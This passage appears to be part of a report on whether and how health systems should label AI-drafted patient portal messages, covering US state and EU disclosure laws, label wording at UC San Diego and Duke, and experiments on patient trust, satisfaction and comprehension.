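Texas is the main state to check. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Akerman. Awesome Capital's *4 states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026), a blog summary, describes a duty to give patients conspicuous written notice, before or at the time of the interaction, whenever AI is used in diagnosis or treatment. There is a narrow exception for emergencies. As described, the duty depends on what the AI was used for, and the summary mentions no exemption for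 messages that a clinician has read. An AI draft that interprets a test result could therefore need a notice in Texas and none in California. Whether drafting a reply counts as using AI in diagnosis or treatment depends on the statute and how courts interpret it. A Texas health system can avoid the question by giving the notice.

Mental health has stricter rules. Silverboard and colleagues describe a Maine law that bars licensed professionals from using AI for therapeutic communications, though Manatt Health says the law allows AI-generated treatment recommendations if the professional reviews them. On either account, a Maine therapist can't let a chatbot answer a client's message without review, even if the reply is clearly labelled. In Arizona, behavioural health professionals will need a client's documented informed consent before providing services that involve AI.

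The European Union's AI Act has a rule on chats similar to California's. Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule covers a chat tool that answers patients itself, but probably not a reply that a clinician reads and sends, because the patient is then dealing with the clinician. Article 50 also requires a visible disclosure on some AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, but this does not include private portal messages. Providers must also mark AI output in a machine-readable form, which patients would not see. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission has since proposed changes to parts of the timetable, so a European hospital should check the current dates.

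| Law | Start date | Reply that a licensed clinician has read | Chat that no clinician reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | 1 January 2025 | No label | Label throughout, plus contact instructions |
| California AB 1979 | 1 January 2027 | No label | Barred where the answer legally requires a licence |
| Texas act | 1 January 2026 | Written notice if AI was used in diagnosis or treatment | The same |
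| Maine, mental health only | 29 July 2026 | Accounts differ for therapeutic messages | Barred for therapeutic messages |
| Arizona, behavioural health only | 1 January 2027 | Consent if the service involves AI | The same |
| Oregon, chatbot platforms | 1 January 2027 | No label | Notice that the user is talking to AI, if the tool counts as a chatbot platform |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026, as adopted | Probably no label | Notice, unless it is obvious |

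Some state AI laws have little effect on how clinical messages must be labelled. Louisiana and Rhode Island require providers to notify patients when AI records or documents a visit, but those requirements do not cover portal replies. Colorado rewrote its broad AI law in May 2026. Manatt Health reports that the new version exempts most activities of organisations covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and that a prominent notice on a public website will generally be enough where notice is still required.

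### Whether to label reviewed messages anyway

The Medical Board of California notes that the state's Medical Practice Act does not require physicians to tell patients about AI either. Whether to label a reviewed reply in California is therefore largely an ethical decision.

One argument for labelling starts from autonomy, the patient's right to make informed decisions about their own care. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, argue that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, and that the source of a message is relevant. They cite ethicists who hold that this duty does not depend on whether disclosure makes patients more or less satisfied. (The researchers work at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, and in their own experiment an AI label lowered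 satisfaction slightly.)

They also point to the imbalance of power between patients and clinicians. The clinician knows whether a reply began as an AI draft, and the health system logs it. The patient has only the text and usually can't tell from it. Saying nothing may also mislead patients, because someone who receives a message under a doctor's name has little reason to suspect that the doctor didn't write it. A health system that stays silent because patients might object is using their lack of information to keep them from objecting.

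The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whom Cavalier and colleagues quote, accepts transparency in principle but doubts that notices achieve much. She argues that a bare notice means little to patients, while a full account of the technology, with its risks and benefits, may overwhelm them. This is a strong objection to a label that only mentions AI. A patient who reads "AI helped to write this message" above advice on a new heart drug doesn't learn whether a doctor chose the dose or what to do differently. The label would serve the patient's autonomy better if it also said who read the message and how to ask that person about it.

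A different objection came up at UC San Diego Health, where the committee that oversees AI debated whether to label replies at all. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* reports that members brought up other documentation shortcuts that clinicians use and the concern that mentioning AI might alarm patients. The comparison has some force, since clinicians have long pasted standard paragraphs into messages without a label. But someone at the clinic has usually approved a standard paragraph, and an error in it can be found once and fixed for everybody. A model composes new text about one patient, so an error may appear only in that message. This difference mostly disappears if a clinician checks every sentence, so the strength of the objection depends on how thoroughly clinicians review the drafts.

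UC San Diego decided to label AI-assisted replies. In an article quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, three of its leaders argued that these replies may stand out from a clinician's usual style, and that patients might then question whether they are authentic. This argument is practical, since a patient who discovers on her own that software drafted her doctor's message may trust the next one less than if the clinic had told her. The argument weakens as models get better at imitating a particular doctor's style, whereas the arguments from autonomy and power do not.

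Cavalier and colleagues also mention letting each patient choose whether to be told that AI drafted a message, which they consider ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice. A portal could store the choice as a setting, but patients would have to choose before they knew what kinds of messages it would affect.

### What the public wants

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 72 per cent said it was extremely or very important that a provider tells them about using AI in their healthcare, and only 7 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*).

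The survey also asked whether providers should tell patients about AI in particular tasks:

| Task | Should tell | Need not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing medical scans | 81% | 10% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% | 11% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 25% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% |

The list of tasks did not include drafting portal messages. The closest task was explaining lab results, and clinicians do much of that through the portal. Fewer people wanted to be told about AI in clerical tasks, which fits AB 3030's distinction between clinical and administrative messages. But a majority still wanted to know when AI was used for scheduling, and California does not require notice for that.

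The questions did not mention whether a clinician checks the AI's work, so the survey can't show whether people would accept California's exemption. It is also easy to tell a survey that you want to be told, and the same people might stop reading labels that appeared on every reminder. White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want notice about scans, diagnoses and lab results, so an average leaves out some differences between groups.

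Sixty-three per cent of people also wanted more say over whether AI is used in their care, while 21 per cent were comfortable with the say they had. A label gives patients a say only if it comes with a way to act on it, such as asking for a reply without AI. Many people also know very little about how AI is used in their care. Forty-six per cent were unsure whether their providers had ever used it. Of the 16 per cent who said their providers had, only 22 per cent felt they understood extremely or very well how it was used.

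### Two labels in use

When a clinician uses an AI draft, UC San Diego labels the message "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name. California law doesn't require this label, because a licensed clinician has read the message.

Duke chose its wording with help from patients. Clinicians and patient experience experts wrote five statements to disclose the AI while keeping patients comfortable with it. The researchers sent them to the 1,455 people who had answered at least one survey in their earlier experiment, and 893 ranked them. The most common first choice, at 33 per cent, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". Cavalier and colleagues wrote that Duke was adopting it.

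About a third of the 893 respondents (some 295 people) put the same statement first. An even split among the five statements would have given each 20 per cent, so this was a clear favourite, but two-thirds of respondents chose a different one. The respondents were volunteers on a patient advisory committee, and those who answered the original surveys were older and more educated than those who did not. The favourite was also the shortest statement, which the researchers took as a sign that patients prefer brevity. People may equally have liked being told that the doctor wrote the message, and a ranking can't distinguish between these reasons.

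It also can't show what people understood, because every candidate label was written to reassure and nobody tested whether readers could say afterwards what the AI had done. The table compares the favourite with UC San Diego's sentence and with what AB 3030 requires on an unreviewed message.

| What the label tells the patient | UC San Diego | Duke's favourite | AB 3030 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
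| That AI was involved | Only as "generated automatically" | Only as "automated tools" | Yes |
| Who wrote the text | Software wrote part of it | The doctor, with support | Generative AI |
| Whether a clinician checked it | Yes, by name | Only by implication | No |
| How to reach a person | No | No | Yes |

The label favoured at Duke is probably the less informative of the two in use. "Automated tools" could mean a spellchecker, and "written by Dr. T." credits the doctor with text that a model may have composed almost entirely. A patient who learned that a model had done so would be unlikely to call the doctor the writer.

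UC San Diego's sentence tells patients more, but it also makes more claims that can be false. "Edited" is untrue when the physician sends a draft unchanged, and "part of this message" is untrue when the model wrote all of it. A fixed sentence will be wrong for some replies, so the wording should depend on how each reply was drafted and edited.

For a reviewed reply, a label could read: "AI drafted this message. Ana Ruiz, a registered nurse, read it before sending it. If anything looks wrong, reply here to reach her." For an unreviewed reply, it could read: "AI wrote this message. No clinician has read it. To speak to a nurse, call this number." No study has tested these labels, and the first is about twice as long as the one patients ranked highest in the Duke study. Those patients might well have ranked it last, particularly if the phrase "if anything looks wrong" worried them.

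The record system could fill in most of the details from its logs. The logs do not show how carefully Ana Ruiz read the text, so "read" is a safer word than "reviewed".

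## What a label does to trust and satisfaction

Health systems that hesitate to label AI-drafted replies often worry that the label will reduce patients' trust. Experiments mostly find that people rate a message lower when they believe AI wrote it, though the drop is usually small. But nearly all the messages in these experiments were accurate, so the experiments don't measure whether a label makes people more wary of a bad reply.

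### The Duke experiment

The experiment closest to portal messaging is the one that Duke ran before it asked patients to rank label wordings. Between 31 October and 11 December 2023, Cavalier and colleagues sent invented message exchanges to the 2,511 members of the health system's patient advisory committee, and 1,455 responded. The researchers varied three features of each exchange:

- The topic was a routine refill, a side effect of a medicine, or a scan that might show cancer.
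- The true author of the reply was either a team of physicians or GPT-3.5.
- The label named AI as the author, named a human, or was missing.

The researchers tested all 18 combinations (3 × 2 × 3) in a full factorial experiment. They deliberately mislabeled some replies, showing a physician's reply under an AI label or an AI reply under a human one, to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the writing. Each person received three surveys over three weeks, one for each topic, and rated their satisfaction, the usefulness of the information and how cared for they felt on a scale from 1 to 5.

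People preferred the AI's writing. They rated its replies 0.30 points higher than the physicians' for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for feeling cared for. They reported being satisfied in 85 per cent of ratings for AI replies, compared with 76 per cent for the physicians' replies.

The AI label had the opposite effect, lowering satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.22) and by 0.09 points compared with no label (0.01 to 0.17). With an AI label, 78 per cent of people were satisfied, compared with 81 per cent with no label and 82 per cent with a human label. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the human label and no label, perhaps because people assume that a human wrote a message unless they learn otherwise. The researchers suggest this explanation but did not ask people what they had assumed.

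The researchers also tested whether the label's effect depended on other factors. They had expected the label to do more damage to a message about cancer, for example, than to one about a refill, but its effect did not vary significantly with the message's topic or true author. Age, gender, race, education and employment made no significant difference to the effects either. Modest differences could still exist, because the sample may have been too small to reveal them.

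### What 0.13 points means

The 0.13-point drop in satisfaction is an average of whole-number ratings. It could come from 13 people in every hundred giving a rating one point lower while the other 87 kept theirs the same. With an AI label instead of a human one, four fewer people in every hundred were satisfied.

The smaller difference, 0.09, is the relevant one for a clinic deciding whether to label its AI drafts, because the clinic would otherwise send them without a label. This difference amounts to about three fewer satisfied people in every hundred, and its confidence interval nearly reaches zero.

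The label also lowered ratings by less than the AI's writing raised them. There was no clear interaction between the two effects, so they can be added, which puts a labelled AI reply about 0.21 points above an unlabelled reply from a physician. A clinic shouldn't count on that gain, because the 0.30-point advantage for AI writing comes from only six texts, one by AI and one by physicians for each topic. The confidence interval reflects differences between respondents, not between writers, and three other physicians might have written better-rated replies. The AI replies also tended to be longer and more detailed, and in the live pilots clinicians rewrote much of what the model drafted. The estimate of the label's effect is more reliable, because the same six texts appeared under every label.

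### Whether patients show automation bias

Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients may prefer whatever seems to come from their clinician, the reverse of automation bias, and this is a fair description of their results. They also suggest that patients do not have automation bias, but that doesn't follow from the results.

Automation bias does harm when someone accepts a machine's wrong output. In this experiment, physicians had checked the AI replies for accuracy and made small changes before respondents saw them, so no respondent had a wrong AI reply to accept. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to what people would have done with a wrong reply. If a reply had told a patient to double a dose that she should have halved, the AI label might have led her to rate the message 4 instead of 5, but she might still have taken the double dose.

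The lower ratings also do not show that patients became better at judging which messages to trust. The label lowered satisfaction with accurate messages, and the researchers detected no difference between its effect on the AI's replies and its effect on physicians' replies, where the label was false.

The experiment has other limits. Participants judged invented cases, so they did not have the worry that comes with their own scan. They were volunteers from a single health system, and those who responded were more likely to be white than those who did not. The researchers measured satisfaction, usefulness and feeling cared for, but not trust. The label presented AI as the author, whereas an accurate label on a message reviewed by a clinician would also mention the clinician.

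### The same advice under different labels

Mentioning the clinician may not help much. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same four online exchanges, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. They told some people that a physician had written the answers, others that an AI chatbot had, and others that AI and a physician had written them together. The joint label was accurate, because ChatGPT had generated the answers and a physician had edited and checked them.

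In the first of their two experiments, people rated the advice as less reliable under the AI label than under the physician label, by 0.28 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the physician label would give the higher rating about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label had no effect. The joint label lowered reliability ratings by a similar amount, 0.29 standard deviations. Empathy ratings followed the same pattern, but people found the advice equally easy to understand under every label.

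The second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population, gave similar results and also found that people were less willing to follow the advice if they believed AI had been involved. Willingness to follow advice is closer to reliance than satisfaction is, and the decrease was a change for the worse because a physician had checked the advice. The researchers also let people save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. Nineteen per cent did so under both the physician label and the AI label, and 23 per cent under the joint label. These differences were not significant, so people were apparently curious about the platform even when they trusted it less.

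These findings are discouraging for a label such as UC San Diego's, which tells patients that a named physician reviewed and edited the message. But the doctor in the experiment was a stranger on an imaginary website. Patients may react differently to the name of a physician they have seen for years, which Reis and colleagues did not test. They cite another study in which people trusted a combination of human and AI significantly more after an assurance that humans would keep making the decisions.

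Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested a setting more like a patient portal. In July 2025, they showed 1,502 US adults health advice attributed to one of three sources: "Nurse Dobson", a registered nurse replying through a patient portal; an "AI nurse" trained on medical data; or ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the advice's credibility at an average of 3.53 when it was attributed to the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Describing the AI as a medical specialist did not make its advice more credible. The gap was narrower when people judged whether the patient should take the advice, with averages of 3.36 out of 4 for the human nurse and about 3.2 for both AI sources.

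All the advice was accurate, but half of the participants read counterintuitive advice. For example, someone with chest discomfort who was unlikely to be having a heart attack was advised to manage acid reflux rather than go to an emergency room. Counterintuitive advice scored 0.34 points lower for credibility than intuitive advice, a difference about as large as the effect of the source. This penalty was larger for chest pain (0.48 points) than for a question about diet (0.20). It did not differ significantly between the nurse and AI sources, so the AI label made people slightly more doubtful of all the advice without making them scrutinize the counterintuitive advice more. A clinic that labels a correct but surprising reply as AI-drafted should expect both penalties, and would do well to explain the reasoning in the message.

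A label does not lower trust for everyone. Landrum and colleagues also measured scepticism of medicine by asking people whether they thought they understood their own health better than most doctors and preferred home remedies. More sceptical people rated the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18) and did not appear for ChatGPT, but it suggests that some patients' trust can rise even when the average drops slightly.

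Both teams excluded people who could not correctly name the supposed source, which removed 9 per cent of Reis and colleagues' second sample. The results therefore apply to people who noticed the label. In a real portal some patients will skip over it, which would make the average loss of trust smaller, but only because those patients would not know that AI was involved.

### What the AI did for the clinician

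People also react to what the AI was used for. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In one version, the doctor used no AI. In another, the AI only highlighted features in images of the retina. In a third, it also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed before deciding.

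On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 without AI and 5.37 with highlighting, which is not a significant difference. Trust fell to 5.00 when the AI suggested a diagnosis, but willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three versions.

In their comments, many participants worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, and some wanted the doctor to commit to a view before seeing it. The researchers tested this in a second experiment with 570 people. When the doctor looked at the patient's images and the AI's output together, trust was 0.64 points lower with a suggested diagnosis than with highlighting alone. When the doctor judged the images first, the difference fell to about 0.18 points and was no longer significant. The participants were about 25 on average and were imagining an eye clinic, but their worry was well founded,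 because physicians in the experiments on wrong AI advice did give up correct answers.

A drafted reply is more like a suggested diagnosis than a highlighted image, because the model proposes the answer. If the German results carry over, patients might accept an AI draft more readily when they know that the clinician decided what to say before reading it. A health system could truthfully put this on a label only if its inbox hid the draft until the clinician had decided.

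Telling patients more about the clinician's work could also backfire. MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026) describes an experiment at Pennsylvania State University with a simulated doctor called Dr. Alex. People had more confidence in Dr. Alex's recommendation when an AI chatbot agreed with it. When the chatbot disagreed, they perceived more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like, so the result may not apply to real doctors. If it does, a patient who learns that her physician overruled the AI might trust the physician less, even though physicians are supposed to overrule bad drafts.

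People seem to assume the worst when they get no detail about how AI is used. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which 1,276 US adults saw invented advertisements for family doctors, some of which said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Any mention of AI, even for administration, lowered ratings of the doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy, and made people less willing to book an appointment. The effects did not differ significantly between the three uses. But an advertisement is an odd place to mention administrative software, and people may have wondered why the doctor brought it up.

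The table sets these results beside Duke's.

| Experiment | What people rated | What they read about AI | Drop in the average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalier and colleagues | Satisfaction with a message, 1 to 5 | AI wrote the message | 0.13 against a human label, 0.09 against none |
| Landrum and colleagues | Credibility of advice, 1 to 5 | An AI nurse or ChatGPT gave the advice | 0.40 or 0.32 against a human nurse |
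| Reis and colleagues, advertisements | Trustworthiness of a doctor, 1 to 5 | The doctor uses AI | 0.22 to 0.27 |
| Schaffernak and colleagues, first experiment | Trust in a doctor's decisions, 1 to 7 | AI suggested a diagnosis | 0.28 |
| Schaffernak and colleagues, first experiment | Trust in a doctor's decisions, 1 to 7 | AI highlighted parts of an image | None |

Among the experiments that used a five-point scale, satisfaction fell the least. This may be because a patient can like a thorough, friendly reply and still doubt whether it is right. If so, a clinic that tracks only satisfaction after introducing a label will underestimate the loss of trust. The samples and texts differ too much for the table to prove this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat Duke's 0.13 as the effect of a label on trust.

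### Liking the text but not the label

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) found the same split as at Duke. They showed 142 online participants answers to health questions by GPT-4 and by human professionals, labelled some of each as human and some as AI, and measured trust directly with a 13-item questionnaire. Participants trusted GPT-4's answers more than the professionals', but trusted answers labelled as human more than those labelled as AI. The researchers had asked GPT-4 for answers about as long as the human ones, so length alone can't explain why people preferred them. However, nearly two-thirds of the participants were aged 18 to 24, and the questions were general, such as what to do for burns.

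The pattern extends to emotional support. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak separated who wrote a message from who the recipient thought wrote it. USC Marshall, the researchers' business school, reports that AI messages made people feel more heard than human messages did, but that people felt less heard when they learned a message came from AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects cancelled out when the labels were accurate, so people felt equally heard by AI and by humans. At Duke, the writing had a larger effect than the label, so whether an honestly labelled AI message does better than a human one seems to depend on the setting.

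The preference for AI's writing also has limits. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* compared chatbot and physician replies to people with cancer. A panel of patients found the chatbot's educational replies about as trustworthy as the physicians'. When replies involved a medical decision, the panel rated the chatbot's "not trustworthy" or "slightly trustworthy" 49 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the physicians'. The patients also judged these chatbot replies much less complete, so they may have trusted them less because of real gaps in the text. Doubting particular replies because they leave things out is more useful than distrusting anything with an AI label.

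In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, Robinson, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked five men aged 56 to 82 to rate answers about enlarged prostates from four urologists and two chatbots, and to guess whether a human or a chatbot wrote each one. The men rated the chatbots' answers as more empathetic (3.0 out of 5, against 2.1 for the urologists'). But they gave higher empathy scores to answers they thought were human (2.7) than to those they thought came from a chatbot (2.1). The men saw no labels, unlike participants in the relabelling experiments with which this study is sometimes grouped. The men may have marked answers down because they suspected a chatbot, or they may have guessed that a chatbot wrote the answers they found cold.

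### Whether people can tell without a label

The five men guessed the author correctly 59 per cent of the time. They would have scored 67 per cent by answering "urologist" every time, since urologists wrote two-thirds of the answers.

Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) ran a larger test, reported in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*. They took ten real patient questions from a health record, asked ChatGPT for replies about as long as the provider's, and had 392 US adults guess whether the chatbot or the provider wrote each reply. Participants correctly identified 65.5 per cent of the chatbot replies and 65.1 per cent of the human ones, while random guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy ranged from 49 to 86 per cent across questions.

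Patients reading their own messages would probably be worse at recognizing AI writing. The participants knew that exactly half of the replies came from a chatbot, and they earned a bonus for correct answers. Patients have no such hint or incentive. The researchers also used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and newer models write more naturally. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026) found little evidence that people can tell AI health advice from human advice. Neither training in how to spot AI text nor living with the condition discussed (diabetes or back pain) helped. People relied on clues in the text that were often misleading.

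Even 65 per cent accuracy would be of little use in a portal, because most replies contain no AI text. Suppose that 20 of every 100 replies began as AI drafts, roughly the rate at the New York health system. A patient who was right 65 per cent of the time would correctly suspect 13 of those 20, but would also suspect 28 of the 80 replies that a person wrote from scratch. More than two-thirds of the 41 replies she suspected would contain no AI text.

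Suspecting that AI was involved can affect how people receive a message, even one labelled as human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI wrote every reply but some were labelled as human. The more people believed that AI had edited a "human" reply, the less empathetic they found it. A clinic that doesn't mention AI therefore can't assume that all its patients will take each message for their doctor's own work. Duke's respondents seemed to take unlabelled messages for human ones in 2023, but more people may suspect AI as they learn that clinics use it. Reliably labelling AI-drafted replies would then also help protect replies that a clinician wrote alone from that suspicion.

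### What is missing from real care

No known study has randomly assigned labels to the replies that patients receive about their own care. Guo and colleagues found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, but most used simulated or de-identified messages. In the smaller set that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians usually rated the drafts and patients seldom did. Yan's pilot collected patients' opinions of drafts from a live system, but from only five patient advisers.

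The nearest evidence comes from patients who used a chatbot. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) cites interviews by Moore and colleagues with people who had used one built into their health system's record software. The patients generally found it helpful. Some, particularly those from groups with historical reasons to distrust the health system, said they trusted it more because it was convenient and they did not feel judged. The interviews covered only people willing to try the chatbot, and did not compare labelled with unlabelled messages.

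The label's effect in real care could be larger or smaller than in the experiments. A patient waiting for a biopsy result has far more at stake than a volunteer reading about an imaginary scan, and may be more upset to learn that software wrote the reply. But she knows her doctor and can ask about the message at her next visit. She might also see the same label twenty times a year and stop noticing it. None of the experiments above followed people through months of labelled messages from the same clinic.

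### When patients find out later

A comparison between a label and no label doesn't account for the patients who will get no label but find out about the AI anyway, perhaps from a receptionist's remark or a news story about the clinic.

The best evidence on how discovering AI use affects trust comes from outside medicine. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied tasks ranging from communications to artistry. Across 13 experiments, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, which the researchers attributed to a loss of perceived legitimacy, according to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026). The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text, or that a human had reviewed it. Trust fell further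 when somebody else exposed the use of AI, which Schilke calls "the worst possible outcome".

Whether a clinic loses more trust by labelling AI-drafted messages or by staying silent depends on how many patients would find out that AI was used. Suppose a label lowers trust by one unit for each patient who reads it, and a later discovery lowers it by three units for each patient who makes it. Silence then loses more trust only if over a third of patients find out. If discovery lowers trust by ten units, the threshold falls to one patient in ten. Nobody has measured these quantities for portal messages. The chance of discovery probably grows over time, since a patient may exchange messages with the same clinic for years, and a single discovery could make her doubt all the earlier replies.

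Within medicine, the evidence on how patients react when they discover that they have been messaging an AI is one anecdote. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who had been messaging a clinic representative called Jennifer about refills and an appointment. Jennifer was kind and friendly, and they also chatted about personal matters. When the patient arrived at the clinic and asked to say hello, she learned that Jennifer was a chatbot. The researchers ask whether the discomfort many patients feel in such cases comes from having been misled or from having formed a relationship with something that isn't human.

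A reviewed message is a milder case. A patient who finds out that AI drafted her doctor's reply has been misled about who chose the words, but her doctor is real and did read and send it. She may still feel deceived if the reply was warm. In the live pilots, the pleasantries were the part of the draft physicians tended to keep, so her doctor could well not have written the sentence that made her feel cared for.

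The negative effect of a label may also change as AI becomes more familiar. Cavalier and colleagues expect patients to get used to AI-written replies, while Schilke and Reimann, in a summary published by the University of Arizona, are unsure whether the penalty for disclosure will fade. Landrum and colleagues still found a penalty in their July 2025 experiment, nearly two years after Duke's.

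## What patients understand of the message and of the label

A patient who gets a labelled reply should learn from the medical content what to do, and from the label who wrote the message, who checked it and who is responsible for it. She may understand one but not the other. For example, she might take the right dose but believe that her doctor typed every word, or know that AI drafted the reply but misread the dose.

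### How AI drafts differ from clinicians' replies

Every study in Hu and colleagues' review that compared lengths found that AI drafts were longer than clinicians' replies. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and clinicians' replies 254, or roughly 240 words against 40. Asking for simpler language doesn't necessarily shorten the text. When ChatGPT rewrote clinic letters for patients in *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language*, the average letter grew from 244 words to 348.

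The extra text in AI drafts is often background information. In the oncology study that found dangerous drafts, GPT-4's drafts contained more education than the physicians' replies but fewer direct instructions. A patient who wants to know whether to come in today may have to search the message for the answer.

Findings conflict on whether AI replies are harder to read than clinicians' replies. Of the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, one found the AI replies more linguistically complex, and two found the clinicians' replies more readable. In a fourth, health professionals rated the AI replies as more readable. All four used GPT-4 or older models, and in one of them better prompts made the text easier to read. Clinicians' edits may also help. In *Poetic or Prosaic?*, a study of 30 primary care physicians, the messages the physicians sent were more readable than the AI drafts, though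 also longer.

Many of these comparisons use readability formulas, which score a text by the length of its words and sentences. AI text often scores as too hard. US guidance recommends writing for patients at a sixth- to eighth-grade level, but *Quality of AI-generated exercise awareness messages for older adults* found that three models wrote at a tenth- to eleventh-grade level.

Readability formulas are a poor guide to whether patients will understand a particular message. *Language complexity of patient-physician chat communication on hypertension control* scored messages from German medical practices on the Flesch scale, where higher means easier. Messages from practice staff averaged 92.6, but an automated notice that means "A new medication plan has been uploaded" scored 27.75, which counts as difficult. It scored low because two of its six German words have many syllables, but few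 patients would misunderstand it. "Hold the ACE if your K is up" would score as very easy, but many patients would not know that it means to stop a blood pressure drug if their potassium is high. In a randomised trial with 60 patients, *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension*, spelling out abbreviations in health records raised comprehension scores from 62 to 95 per cent.

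### Tests of comprehension

A better method is to ask readers questions about the text and count the right answers. Studies that did this show that AI can make professional documents easier to understand. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) gave 341 Italian adults either an invented hospital discharge letter or GPT-4's rewrite of it, without mentioning AI. The median comprehension score was 4 out of 5 for the rewrite and 2 for the original. The two letters scored almost the same on an Italian readability formula, so the formula alone would not have shown the improvement.

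The rewrite helped most among the groups that found the original hardest to understand. Readers without a healthcare background had a median score of 1 on the original letter and 3.5 on the rewrite, compared with 3 and 4 for readers with one. People whose first language was not Italian understood the original significantly less well than native speakers, but the gap was smaller with the rewrite. People with higher health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information) scored better whichever letter they read. The study is weakened because the researchers assigned people to a letter by whether their age was odd or even, and because about a quarter dropped out before finishing the questions.

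Two randomised studies found that people understood texts better after a language model had simplified them. Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, recruited 576 people without medical training and tested five kinds of hospital document. For an MRI report, participants answered 53.7 per cent of questions correctly with the original and 80.3 per cent with ChatGPT's version. The gain was much smaller in a Google study of 4,563 people, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), where simplification raised correct answers by 3.9 percentage points. Google's 31 texts ranged from biology to law and finance, and its method was designed to lose as little detail as possible, which may have limited how much simpler the texts became.

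But these studies don't show that an AI draft is clearer than a clinician's own reply. Their originals were mostly technical texts, whereas a nurse answering a patient is already writing for a layperson. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025; a different Guo from the one who led the review of portal messaging) offers a closer comparison. In this study, 150 people without medical training read plain-language summaries of research papers, written by either humans or AI. Readers rated the two kinds about equally, and the AI summaries scored better on readability formulas, but people answered more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. Some of these readers had rushed or failed attention checks, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

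People are also unreliable judges of their own understanding. In that study, higher ratings of understanding went with only slightly better scores. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) found no correlation between the two among 50 readers of health summaries. These readers scored higher on average after asking a chatbot questions and getting a personalised summary (9.83 points) than after reading an expert's standard summary (9.03), but they always read the standard summaries first, so practice may have helped.

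None of the 23 studies in Hu and colleagues' review tested whether patients understood a drafted reply. A clinic therefore can't assume that its AI drafts are clearer than its nurses' replies, even if patients say they like the drafts.

### UC San Diego's assistant for test results

In *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues (2026) gave volunteer patients at UC San Diego Health access to a test copy of the portal that held their own results. Patients could open a result and ask an AI assistant about it. The assistant was instructed to write at a sixth-grade level and never to invent results. Its answers went straight to patients, so they count as unreviewed messages.

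The 131 adults who completed the survey gave the assistant an average of 81.0 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire that scores ease of use from 0 to 100. About 77 per cent said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. Their average age was 60 and 82.4 per cent had a degree, so they were probably not the patients most likely to struggle with a test result. Those without a degree rated their likelihood of using it again about half a point higher on a five-point scale. The researchers take this as a sign that the assistant could help patients who find results hard to interpret.

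That may be right, but the study did not measure comprehension. The researchers did not log the assistant's answers or check them systematically for errors, beyond some initial reviews, so a fluent but wrong answer could have received a high usability score.

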